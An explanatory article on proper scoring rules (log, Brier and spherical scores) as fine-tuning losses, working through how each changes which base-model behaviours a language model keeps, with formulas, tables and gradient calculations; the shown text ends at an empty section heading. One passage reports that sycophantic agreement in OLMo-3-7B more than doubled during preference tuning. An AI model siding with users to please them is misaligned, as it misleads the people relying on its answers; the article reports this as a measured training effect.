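# How the choice of proper scoring rule in fine-tuning changes what a language model keeps of its base behaviour

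## What is a proper scoring rule, and how does one become a training loss?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast against the actual outcome. The forecast may be a meteorologist's 70% chance of sun or a language model's 70% chance that the next word is "the". The rule is proper if forecasters can never expect a better grade by stating probabilities they don't believe. There are many proper rules, but developers of language models almost always train with the log score, under the name of cross-entropy loss. Other proper rules penalize the same error differently. This matters in fine-tuning, where developers want to change some of what a model learned from raw text and keep the rest.

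### From base model to assistant

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands, and the softmax function turns those numbers into positive probabilities that sum to one. To produce text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. A "behaviour" is a pattern in these distributions. For example, a model is often rude if it puts substantial probability on the tokens that begin and continue rude replies.

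Training starts from random parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. The result is a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says base models "treat instructions as text to complete" rather than as commands. If a user types in a question, the model may produce an answer, another question, or the kind of rude reply found on internet forums.

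Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of example conversations, whose answers show how the developers want the model to respond. The loss commonly covers only the answer's tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) takes OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its later training stages and uses cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens for supervised fine-tuning.

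Preference tuning uses comparisons or rewards instead of example answers to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a separate reward model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to a frozen reference model, usually a copy of itself from the start of the stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts both methods as preference fine-tuning. Many recent pipelines finish with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem, for example. The order of the stages varies. Among the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B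 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of OLMo 3 7B went from base model to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning.

### Grading a forecast

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains scoring rules with the example of paying a friend to forecast the weather. She believes tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.7, cloudy with 0.2 and rainy with 0.1. The obvious scheme, paying her the probability she gave to whatever happens, rewards her for lying. If she states her true beliefs, she expects to earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, she expects to earn 0.7.

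Some notation makes this exact. Write p for the distribution the forecaster states, q for the one she believes (or the true one), and S(p, i) for the score she gets when outcome i occurs. Her expected score is

S(p, q) = Σᵢ qᵢ S(p, i).

The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when p = q. Strictness matters because a rule that gives every forecast a score of zero is proper, since lying gains nothing, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be honest. Scores here are rewards, so higher is better, and the training loss is the score with its sign reversed. Some papers treat scores as rewards and others treat them as losses, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

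In 1950, Glenn Brier proposed the quadratic score, now called the Brier score, because he wanted a rule for weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy gave the first clear general statement of properness in 1956. The spherical score came out of work on eliciting opinions in the 1960s. It divides the probability assigned to the outcome by the length of the probability vector, ‖p‖ = √(Σⱼ pⱼ²).

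The table applies these rules to the weather forecast (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), using natural logarithms. The last two columns give the forecaster's expected score if she reports her beliefs and if she claims to be certain of sun.

| Rule | S(p, i) | Sun | Cloud | Rain | Expected, honest | Expected, "certain sun" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain probability | pᵢ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
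| Log | log pᵢ | −0.36 | −1.61 | −2.30 | −0.80 | −∞ |
| Brier | 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ² | 0.86 | −0.14 | −0.34 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Spherical | pᵢ / ‖p‖ | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.735 | 0.700 |

Many authors subtract 1 from the Brier score, which makes it minus the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (a vector with 1 for what happened and 0 elsewhere). Subtracting 1 doesn't change which forecast is best.

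The honest forecast has the best expected score under the log, Brier and spherical rules, but its margin over false certainty varies widely. False certainty worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.14 and her expected spherical score by only 0.035. It makes her expected log score infinitely worse, because she has given probability zero to outcomes that will occur three times in ten. The rules use different units, so the two finite numbers are not directly comparable, but the log penalty would remain infinite under any rescaling.

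The plain-probability rule is not proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it the linear score and note that it encourages forecasters to put too much weight on the outcomes they think most likely. The corresponding training loss, the plain-probability loss, is −p on the target token.

### One convex function behind each rule

All strictly proper rules have a common construction, which goes back to McCarthy and to Leonard Savage's work of 1971. Take a strictly convex function G defined on probability vectors: a bowl. At the stated forecast p, draw the plane tangent to the bowl. The score for outcome i is the height of that plane above the point eᵢ, the distribution that puts all its probability on i:

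S(p, i) = G(p) + ⟨∇G(p), eᵢ − p⟩,

where ∇G is the gradient of G and the angle brackets denote the dot product. Gneiting and Raftery proved the rigorous version. Every strictly proper rule has this form for some strictly convex G, and every such G yields a strictly proper rule, given a mild regularity condition that allows a score of −∞ only for outcomes with stated probability zero. Where G has a kink, a subgradient (the slope of any plane that touches the bowl from below) takes the place of the gradient.

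The picture also shows why honesty pays. A forecaster who believes q but states p expects the average of the heights above the corners, weighted by q, and that average is the height of the plane above q. A strictly convex bowl lies above its tangent plane everywhere except at the point of contact. Stating q earns G(q); stating anything else earns less. The shortfall is

D(q ‖ p) = G(q) − G(p) − ⟨∇G(p), q − p⟩,

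the *Bregman divergence* of G. For training, let q be the distribution that the text comes from and p the model's distribution. The expected loss is then −G(q) + D(q ‖ p). No model can do anything about the first term, so the second, the excess loss, is all that training can reduce.

For the log score, G is Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, the negative of Shannon's entropy. Put into the formula for D, it gives

D(q ‖ p) = Σⱼ qⱼ log(qⱼ / pⱼ),

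the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the Brier score, G is Σⱼ pⱼ² and its gradient is 2p. The tangent formula then reads Σⱼ pⱼ² + 2pᵢ − 2Σⱼ pⱼ², which is the Brier score as the table has it, and the divergence is plain squared distance, Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)². The 0.14 that false certainty cost the weather forecaster is the squared distance between (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (1, 0, 0).

The spherical score comes from G(p) = ‖p‖, and its divergence is

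D(q ‖ p) = ‖q‖ − (p · q) / ‖p‖ = ‖q‖ (1 − cos θ),

with θ the angle between the two vectors. It vanishes only when p and q point the same way, and two vectors that each sum to one can do that only if they are equal. (Gneiting and Raftery's technical report prints ‖q‖ in the denominator, which does not follow from its own definition of the divergence.)

Statisticians also compare distributions with f-divergences, which depend on the ratio of the two probabilities for each outcome. Examples are total variation, the Hellinger distance and KL divergence. Waghmare and Ziegel note that KL is the only f-divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule. A result about KL may hold because of the ratios or because of the convex function behind its scoring rule, so it need not extend to both other f-divergences and the divergences of other proper scoring rules.

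### Why text models use the log score

The log score in the table depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, a property statisticians call locality. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how she spread the remaining probability. If she had said (0.7, 0.3, 0) and seen sun, her log score would still be −0.36, but her Brier score would drop from 0.86 to 0.82.

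With three or more possible outcomes, the log score is the only rule that is both proper and local. This result is usually named after José Bernardo, for his 1979 paper *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2012) state it exactly in *Proper Local Scoring Rules on Discrete Sample Spaces*. In the reward convention, a local rule is proper if and only if it has the form a(i) + λ log pᵢ, where λ > 0 and a(i) may depend on the outcome but not on the forecast. Any such rule is also strictly proper.

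McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* contains a short proof for smooth rules, a case McCutcheon credits to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). Suppose the score is f(pᵢ) for some function f. If honesty is optimal, then moving a little probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2 in an honest report q must leave the expected score unchanged to first order, so q₁f′(q₁) = q₂f′(q₂). With three or more outcomes, q₁ and q₂ can vary independently, so x f′(x) must be the same for every x. Only multiples of the logarithm, plus a constant, have that property. The plain-probability rule fails because its x f′(x) equals x. With only two outcomes, q₂ is always 1 − q₁, so the condition is far weaker and the Brier score also satisfies it.

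Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether locality is a virtue. McCutcheon supports it by imagining someone who tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters agree that heads has probability 0.7 but disagree about the die. The coin lands heads, so no one rolls the die, yet the Brier score still ranks one forecaster above the other, and it is hard to say what the lower-ranked one did wrong. On the other side, the economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that the log score is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities, such as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, which forecasters seldom have good grounds to tell apart. McCutcheon replies that the penalties stay moderate in practice, at about 40 bits even for a one-in-a-trillion outcome. Selten's complaint applies more strongly to a language model than to a weather forecaster, because most tokens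 in the model's vocabulary have tiny probabilities at any position in a text.

Language modelling settled on the log score for a more practical reason, which *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains. If the outcome being scored is a whole text, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. The Brier score includes a sum of squared probabilities over all of them, which nobody can compute. The log score needs only the probability of the text that occurred. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the text's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

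Shao and colleagues make the other rules usable by applying them to one token at a time. At each position, the possible outcomes are the entries of the vocabulary, and the softmax has already computed their probabilities, so Σⱼ pⱼ² takes little extra computation. The token-level Brier loss for a text is the sum over positions of −2p(actual token) + Σⱼ pⱼ², and the spherical loss works the same way. For these two rules, the sum is no longer the score of the whole text, but it is still strictly proper. Its expected value is lowest only when the model matches the true next-token distribution in every context, and such a model also gives every complete text its true probability.

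"Every context" here means every context in the training data. None of these losses, including cross-entropy, determines what the model should do in a context that the data don't contain. Fine-tuning datasets are small and narrow, so much of the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B with Brier and spherical losses and reported better output quality. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) applies the Brier loss to a different kind of model, which generates text by gradually removing noise from a whole sequence.

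Next-token loss is one of several places where a scoring rule can enter training. The OLMo 2 runs in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* train with cross-entropy on tokens, then with DPO, whose loss is a log score for predicting which of two answers is preferred. The final reinforcement learning stages add a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, for drifting from the reference model. Only the reward in those stages is not based on the log score. It is ten times the output of an automatic checker. A developer could use a proper scoring rule there too, by asking the model to state a probability and scoring that probability against the actual outcome.

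### What can happen to a behaviour

Suppose a base model answers a naive question about cooking with an insult one time in twenty, because forum threads contain such replies. Fine-tuning has *removed* the insult if its probability goes to zero. A softmax never outputs an exact zero from finite numbers, so in practice removal means a probability so small that the insult would not appear in any practical number of samples. Fine-tuning has *reweighted* the insult if it has only become rarer or more common, for example if it drops to one reply in a thousand.

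The insult is *recoverable* if modest sampling, prompting or retraining brings it back. If one reply in a thousand contains an insult, a user who draws a thousand replies has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, so sampling alone is enough. An insult that no longer appears in replies to ordinary questions may also be recoverable, if a prompt laid out like a forum thread or a little training on rude text brings it back. Saying that the insult has been removed therefore describes only the model's probabilities under some range of prompts. The model could still produce it under other prompts, or after a small change to its parameters.

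Reweighting can also make unwanted behaviour more common. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks how often OLMo-3-7B shows sycophantic agreement, which means siding with users to please them. The rate more than doubles in the DPO stage and stays high through the reinforcement learning that follows. It also depends on the preference pairs, since training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to a lower rate than training only on pairs from a heuristic called delta learning. Both runs used the DPO loss, so a fair comparison of losses has to hold the data fixed.

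## If every strictly proper rule has the same optimum, why does the choice matter?

There is a simple argument that the choice among strictly proper losses makes no difference if the data stay the same. For every prompt the data cover, each of these losses is lowest only when the model's distribution p equals q, the distribution of answers in the fine-tuning data.

The shared optimum depends only on the fine-tuning data, not on the base model. Suppose the base model insults one user in twenty and the fine-tuning answers contain no insults. A model with unlimited capacity, trained on unlimited data until the loss stops falling, will end with an insult probability of zero under cross-entropy, Brier loss or spherical loss. It will also lose every other base-model behaviour that the data lack, and reproduce the behaviours the data do contain at exactly the rates found there.

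Every strictly proper loss has the same optimum, so none inherently preserves more of the base model than another. Their effects can differ only because real training departs from the ideal. Developers stop training early, and they often add an explicit penalty for moving away from the base model. The model may also be unable to fit the data, and some of the data may be wrong. In all these cases the trained model doesn't match the target distribution q, and each loss penalizes errors differently.

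### The price of an error

The penalties are easiest to see with two outcomes. Treat a behaviour as a yes-or-no event, such as whether a reply contains an insult, and let q and p now be single numbers, with q the true rate and p the model's rate. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) explains the penalty for an error with a formula from the 1960s, which Mark Schervish put in its most general form in 1989.

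Imagine a crowd of people who each take a precaution if the stated rate is above a personal cutoff c. A needless precaution costs c, and a missing one costs 1 − c. With these costs, someone who knew the true rate would act exactly when q is above c. An error in p therefore hurts only the people whose cutoffs lie between q and p, because everyone else acts as they would have anyway. Each person it hurts loses |c − q| on average. The excess loss adds up these amounts, with a weight w(c) for each cutoff:

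D(q ‖ p) = ∫ |c − q| w(c) dc, over the cutoffs between q and p.

Every smooth proper rule for two outcomes has its own weight function w, the curvature of the convex function G that generates the rule. For small errors, the excess loss is roughly ½ w(q)(p − q)². The table gives the weights and the excess loss for two errors of the same size.

| Rule | Weight w(c) | w(0.5) | w(0.01) | w(0.001) | True 0.1%, model 1% | True 50%, model 50.9% |
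|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/(c(1−c)) | 4 | 101 | 1,001 | 0.0067 | 0.00016 |
| Brier | constant | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 |
| Spherical | (c²+(1−c)²)^(−3/2) | 2.83 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.00004 | 0.00011 |

The Brier score's constant weight depends on the convention, and is 4 if the score adds the squared errors for both outcomes. This equals the log score's weight at even odds. The spherical score's weight never drops below 1. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses (2012)* expresses the same fact by calling the spherical loss "1-strongly proper", meaning that its excess loss is always at least half the squared error in the predicted probability.

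Buja and colleagues derive a more extreme rule than the log score from boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers. That rule's weight at c = 0.001 is nearly 32,000.

Both errors in the table are 0.9 percentage points, so the Brier loss penalises them equally. The log score penalises the error on the rare behaviour by 0.0067 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm), about forty times its penalty for the error on the common one. The spherical loss penalises the error on the rare behaviour about a third as much as the error on the common one.

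For a harmful behaviour that is absent from the fine-tuning data, the log score's excess grows relative to the Brier excess as training makes the behaviour rarer. If the model produces the behaviour at rate p, the log excess is −log(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small, and the Brier excess is 2p². Each tenfold drop in the rate therefore cuts the log excess about tenfold and the Brier excess a hundredfold. At a rate of 1% they are about 0.01 and 0.0002, and at 0.1% they are about 0.001 and 0.000002. An assistant that has a million conversations a day would still produce a thousand incidents a day at 0.1%, but removing them all would lower the Brier loss by only 0.000002.

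However, the log score is also sensitive to rare behaviours that the developers would rather not teach. Suppose 0.1% of the fine-tuning answers are toxic because nobody caught them. A model that gives such answers only one time in a million incurs an extra loss of 0.006 nats under the log score, but just 0.000002 under the Brier loss.

These are the penalties for a finished prediction. How strongly each loss changes the model during training also depends on the softmax. The next section covers the softmax's effect on the gradients.

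### How real training departs from the ideal

Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, describe training as having two phases. The model first approaches the optimum for the data source, then moves away from it as it memorises chance features of the particular dataset. Early stopping is meant to end training near the point where the model is closest to that optimum.

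Sampling accidents matter for rare behaviours. If a source produces insults in 0.1% of answers, a dataset of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, every strictly proper loss on that dataset has its minimum at an insult rate of zero. If developers stop training before the model reaches that minimum, the remaining probability of an insult depends on the loss, because different losses change the model's probabilities along different paths.

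Shao and colleagues observed such differences when they took a translation model already trained with the log score and continued training it with the Brier or spherical loss. Both of those scores improved on test data, while the log score got much worse. This could not have happened if the model had started at the shared optimum, where all three scores are at their best. The model was therefore still some way from that optimum, and the losses changed it in different ways.

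If a model cannot fit the data, different losses produce different models even after training has fully converged. For example, a model might have one adjustable number, which shifts the log-odds of an insult, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount for every prompt. It gets one request for a comic roast for every hundred ordinary questions. The base model insults 1% of the users who ask ordinary questions and 50% of those who ask for a roast. In the fine-tuning data the rates are 0.1% and 50%, and no setting of the number gives both.

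For the same data and base model, cross-entropy is lowest at an insult rate of about 0.34% when users haven't asked for insults and 26% when they have. Compared with the base model, this removes two thirds of the unrequested insults but also half of the requested ones. The Brier loss is lowest at about 0.89% and 47%, close to the base model's rates.

The choice of rule should matter less in a real language model, which has billions of adjustable numbers. Buja and colleagues expect it to matter most for rigid models, such as linear ones, and less for flexible ones. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) concludes that optimising a forecasting model for a particular score helps more the worse the model fits, provided the model is close enough to reality for the score to reward what it should. Fine-tuning often trains only a small set of added parameters,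 so some misfit is plausible even in a large model, but the one-number example exaggerates it.

Misfit also affects comparisons between finished models. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules (2020)* points out that strictly proper rules may rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that even infinite data won't resolve the disagreement. Suppose model A gives the 0.1% behaviour a rate of 1% and is otherwise right, while model B's only mistake is to give the 50% behaviour a rate of 52%. B's excess loss is about 0.0008 under both the log and Brier rules. A's is 0.0067 under the log rule and 0.00016 under the Brier rule, so B ranks higher under the log rule and A ranks higher under the Brier rule.

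Strictly proper losses still share an optimum when some training labels are wrong. Olmin and Lindsten analyse noise that sometimes replaces the right label with a random wrong one. This mixes the true distribution with a uniform one, and every strictly proper loss has its minimum at that mixture. In one of their examples, a small network trained with a fifth of the labels flipped still classified 98.4% of clean test cases correctly, against 99.2% for a network trained on clean labels, but its probabilities were visibly less certain. This matters little for classification, because the most likely label is still usually the right one. But a language model samples tokens from the whole distribution, so putting extra probability on wrong tokens makes it generate them more often.

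The losses do differ in how much they penalize a model for ignoring the noise. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 labels, one of which is certainly correct, and a target that spreads 10% of the probability evenly over all of them. Their example is about label smoothing, where developers blur the target on purpose, but the arithmetic is the same for accidental noise. A model that stays certain of the correct label has an infinite excess loss under the log score, 0.01 under the Brier score and about 0.00005 under the spherical score. Under the Brier and spherical scores, a model can therefore ignore rare mistakes in its data with very little penalty. It can also ignore rare good answers, because the loss is calculated the same way for both.

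Researchers have also designed robust losses, whose minimum doesn't move when labels are noisy. Olmin and Lindsten prove that no such loss is strictly proper. One well-known class is the symmetric losses, whose values over all possible labels add up to a constant. The plain-probability loss is symmetric because its values add up to −1. As with the weather forecast, a model minimises this loss by putting all its probability on the most likely outcome, and moderate random noise doesn't change which outcome that is. Robust losses don't prevent memorisation, since networks trained with them still overfitted to wrong labels in Olmin and Lindsten's experiments.

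Adding a penalty for distance from the base model changes the optimum. Even with unlimited data and capacity, the best model is then a compromise between minimising the loss and staying close to the base model. Which base behaviour it keeps depends on the form of the penalty, as a later section explains.

### Which errors should count most?

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules (2011)* finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper rule to another. Neyman argues that the choice is a value judgement about which differences between probabilities matter. Choosing the log score means judging that 0.01 and 0.001 are very different, whereas the Brier score treats them as nearly the same.

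Neyman gives an example for each score. The log score suits a hurricane forecaster because a 0.1% chance of a major hurricane may not be worth preparing for, while a 1% chance could call for serious preparations and a 10% chance for evacuation. A consultant looking for the closest races in an election can reasonably use the Brier score, because the difference between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of victory matters little for that purpose.

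Harmful behaviour in a widely used assistant looks more like the hurricane. With a million conversations a day, cutting its rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents 9,000 incidents daily, while nobody would notice a change of the same size in how often replies include a greeting, from 50% to 50.9%. But the weight function depends on how probable a behaviour is, not on how much harm it does. Most of the rare events in a language model's distribution are harmless, such as an unusual synonym, and the log score penalises errors in their probabilities just as heavily.

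The standard statistical argument for the log score is that it is efficient. If the model family contains the truth, no other standard method gets closer to it on average in large samples. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression (2023)* uses the log score as a benchmark for other losses because of its well-known optimal properties for estimating parameters.

The weight function w(q) helps explain why. A yes-or-no observation with probability q has variance q(1 − q), and Buja and colleagues show that a proper loss in effect treats that variance as 1/w(q). For the log score, 1/w(q) is exactly q(1 − q). The Brier score treats all observations as equally noisy, so it gives too little weight to those with probabilities near 0 or 1. Buja and colleagues nevertheless warn against overemphasizing efficiency, because they think the real problem with such data is models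 that don't fit.

The log score also protects a developer who doesn't know how others will judge the model. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that for two outcomes its excess loss bounds, up to a constant, the excess of every strictly proper loss that is smooth and convex in the stated probability. For the rules in the table, the weights already show this: the log score's weight is at least as large as the other two at every cutoff. (The spherical loss isn't convex in this sense, but comparing the weights covers it too.)

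The guarantee does not hold in reverse. If a model assigns zero probability to an event whose true probability is 0.1%, its Brier excess is 0.000002 but its log excess is infinite. Many people consider the infinite penalty a virtue, since the event will eventually happen. According to Painsky and Wornell, the drawback of the guarantee is that the log score's excess converges to zero more slowly than those of other scores as the prediction approaches the truth.

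Critics object that the log score's penalty is unbounded. An example to which the model gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ adds 23 nats to the log loss, as much as 33 examples with a probability of one half, even if it is just a typo. A single example can never add more than 2 to the Brier loss, measured as squared distance. Selten's complaint about tiny probabilities is related, and Buja and colleagues add a practical objection. The log score puts so much weight on probabilities near 0 and 1 that a model which can't fit both extremes may classify poorly at both.

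Neyman also compared the rules by how well they motivate careful work. In this model, a forecaster estimates the bias of a coin, which she can flip as often as she likes at a small fixed cost per flip, and is then scored on her forecast. The best rule depends on how one measures her final error. The boosting rule is close to optimal for the average error or the average squared error, the log score for the average fourth power, the Brier score for the sixteenth, and the spherical score for the 128th. Higher powers depend mostly on the largest errors, which tend to occur for coins near even odds, where the spherical score has most of its weight.

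The efficiency argument is weaker in fine-tuning than in pretraining. It depends on the data being a fair sample of what the model should learn, but fine-tuning data are a small, deliberate selection. The infinite penalty for giving an answer zero probability applies only to answers that occur in the data, so it doesn't protect base-model skills that the fine-tuning examples never show. In the contexts the data cover, cross-entropy also penalizes any probability the model still gives to those skills.

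### Where a scoring rule can enter training

Developers can choose a scoring rule, or its associated divergence, at four places in training, and can choose differently at each.

1. In the token loss, the argument about a shared optimum applies in its plainest form.
2. In the tie to the base model, developers could replace the usual KL penalty with another Bregman divergence or an f-divergence.
3. In the loss on preference pairs, there are only two outcomes, so the weight functions above apply directly.
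4. In the reward, the rule grades a probability that the model has written down in its answer, and not the probabilities of its tokens.

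## Which base-model habits does each token loss push against?

Training changes the model's predictions through the *logits*, the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities. For each logit, the training software computes a gradient, which is the slope of the loss as that logit rises. It then adjusts the model's parameters to raise logits with negative gradients and lower those with positive ones.

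### From the loss to the logits

Write zⱼ for the logit of token j, pⱼ for its probability and y for the target, the token that comes next in the fine-tuning example. The softmax sets pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), and its derivative is

∂pᵢ/∂zⱼ = pᵢ(δᵢⱼ − pⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The factor pᵢ means that a rare token's probability hardly responds to its logit. If a token has probability 0.01, raising its logit by 0.1 adds only about 0.001.

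The slope of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, is −1/p_y. Multiplying it by the softmax derivative, p_y(δⱼᵧ − pⱼ), cancels p_y and leaves pⱼ − δⱼᵧ. The Brier loss is −2p_y + N², where N is the length of the probability vector, so N² = Σⱼ pⱼ². Its first term contributes 2p_y(pⱼ − δⱼᵧ) to the gradient and its second contributes 2pⱼ(pⱼ − N²). The same steps give the other two rows of the table.

| Loss | Gradient on the target | Gradient on another token j |
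|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p_y | p_y − 1 | pⱼ |
| Brier, −2p_y + N² | −2p_y(1 − 2p_y + N²) | 2pⱼ(p_y + pⱼ − N²) |
| Spherical, −p_y/N | −(p_y/N)(1 − p_y²/N²) | (p_y/N)(pⱼ²/N²) |
| Plain probability, −p_y | −p_y(1 − p_y) | p_y pⱼ |

The softmax puts a factor of p_y in the target's gradient. Only cross-entropy cancels it, because its slope grows like 1/p_y. The other losses keep the factor, so their gradients on the target shrink as the target becomes less likely.

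These gradients depend on the softmax as well as the loss. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) describes the general theory, which separates a proper loss from the *link* that maps a model's outputs to probabilities. The softmax is the natural link for the log score. The Brier and spherical scores have their own matching links, which would make their gradients equally simple, but language models use the softmax regardless of the loss.

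### When the target is unlikely

Suppose the base model gives four possible next tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the fine-tuning example contains the last one. Then N² is 0.538 and N is 0.734. The table shows the push on each logit, which is the negative gradient.

| Token | Cross-entropy | Brier | Spherical | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.241 | −0.0124 | −0.0070 |
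| 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.131 | −0.0010 | −0.0020 |
| 0.09 | −0.09 | +0.079 | −0.0002 | −0.0009 |
| 0.01 (target) | +0.99 | +0.030 | +0.0136 | +0.0099 |

Cross-entropy pulls on the target about 33 times as hard as the Brier loss and 100 times as hard as plain probability. These ratios overstate the difference, because developers can multiply a loss by any constant and common optimizers partly rescale the gradients. It is fairer to compare the pull on likely and unlikely targets under the same loss. If the example had contained the 0.70 token instead, the pull on it would have been 0.30 under cross-entropy, 0.19 under Brier, 0.085 under spherical and 0.21 under plain probability. Cross-entropy pulls more than three times as hard on the unlikely target as on the likely one, whereas the Brier and spherical losses pull about a sixth as hard on the unlikely target as on the likely one, and plain probability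 about a twentieth as hard.

In the Brier column, the two middle tokens rise more than the target, even though the example doesn't contain them. This happens because the N² term penalizes concentrated predictions whatever the target is. It lowers the logit of every token with a probability above N² and raises all the others. Here N² is 0.538, so it lowers only the 0.70 token. The other term of the loss raises the target's logit, but it contains the factor p_y, which is only 0.01, so the penalty on concentration dominates.

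Because the probabilities must sum to one, a token's probability depends on the other tokens' logits as well as its own. If the four logits could move freely, one small step under any of the four losses would raise the middle tokens' probabilities, because the top token's logit would fall further than theirs. The target would receive 13% of the top token's lost probability under cross-entropy and plain probability, 9% under the spherical loss and 2% under Brier.

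Suppose the 0.70 token begins the base model's habitual reply, and the 0.01 token begins the reply the developers want. Cross-entropy quickly replaces the habit with the wanted reply. The spherical and plain-probability losses barely weaken the habit. The Brier loss weakens it more, but mostly shifts probability to the base model's second and third choices. The weakening disappears as the habitual token's probability approaches 1. If the habitual token has probability 0.99 and the target 0.0001, the Brier loss lowers the habitual token's logit by about 0.02, while cross-entropy lowers it by 0.99.

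Repeating the example would eventually overcome the habit under any of these losses, but some take much longer than others. In the simplest case, there are two tokens whose logits move freely, and training continues until the target reaches 50% probability. Under cross-entropy, a target that starts at 0.01% needs less than twice as long as one that starts at 1%. Under the other three losses, it needs roughly 90 to 100 times as long. Fine-tuning is often too short for that. For example, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made only one pass through their data in *Beyond Log Likelihood*.

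*Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a target may be unlikely because the model lacks some knowledge, or because the model is right and the example is wrong. It uses the term "confident conflicts" for cases where the model firmly predicts something other than the target. Forcing the model to fit such targets may cause large parameter updates and damage what it learned in pretraining. All four losses have the same gradients whether the model or the example is wrong. The Brier, spherical and plain-probability losses therefore protect base behaviour whether or not it should be kept. They protect a correct date from a mistaken fine-tuning answer, but also a rude habit from a polite one.

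### When the target is already likely

Base models already give most tokens in a fine-tuning answer a fairly high probability. On a set of worked maths solutions, Li, Qiu and colleagues found that four base models gave between 73% and 81% of the tokens a probability above 0.55. The next table shows each loss's pull on target tokens of different probabilities, assuming a single rival token has all the remaining probability.

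| Target's probability | Cross-entropy | Brier | Spherical | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.324 | 0.109 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |

The Brier and spherical losses have their largest gradients when the model gives the target token a moderate probability, and much smaller ones when that probability is near 0 or 1. They therefore mostly change predictions where the base model is undecided. The plain probability loss also has a small gradient for unlikely targets, but for likely ones its gradient is almost the same as that of cross-entropy.

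Suppose the model gives 5% of the target tokens a probability of 0.01 and the rest 0.95. The unlikely 5% account for 51% of the total pull under cross-entropy, 18% under Brier, 16% under spherical and 1% under plain probability. A few surprising tokens can therefore supply half the training signal under cross-entropy, and if many of them are mistakes, much of that signal is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also criticise cross-entropy at the opposite end, arguing that it does too little to sharpen predictions that are already confident. This is true only in relative terms, because the gradient of plain probability is the cross-entropy gradient times p_y and so is never larger for any target. Plain probability sharpens the model's predictions because unlikely targets pull so weakly against the sharpening.

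The losses also differ in how they treat rare alternatives. In the four-token example, if the 0.70 token is the target and the 0.01 token begins an insult, cross-entropy lowers the insult's logit by 0.010, plain probability by 0.007, Brier by 0.0034 and spherical by 0.0002. The insult becomes rarer in every case, mainly because the target's rising logit takes probability from every other token. No loss pushes hard against the insult, because the training example doesn't contain it. The insult disappears only once the model is nearly certain of the target, and the Brier and spherical gradients lose most of their size before that point.

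### Losses that lean on the base model

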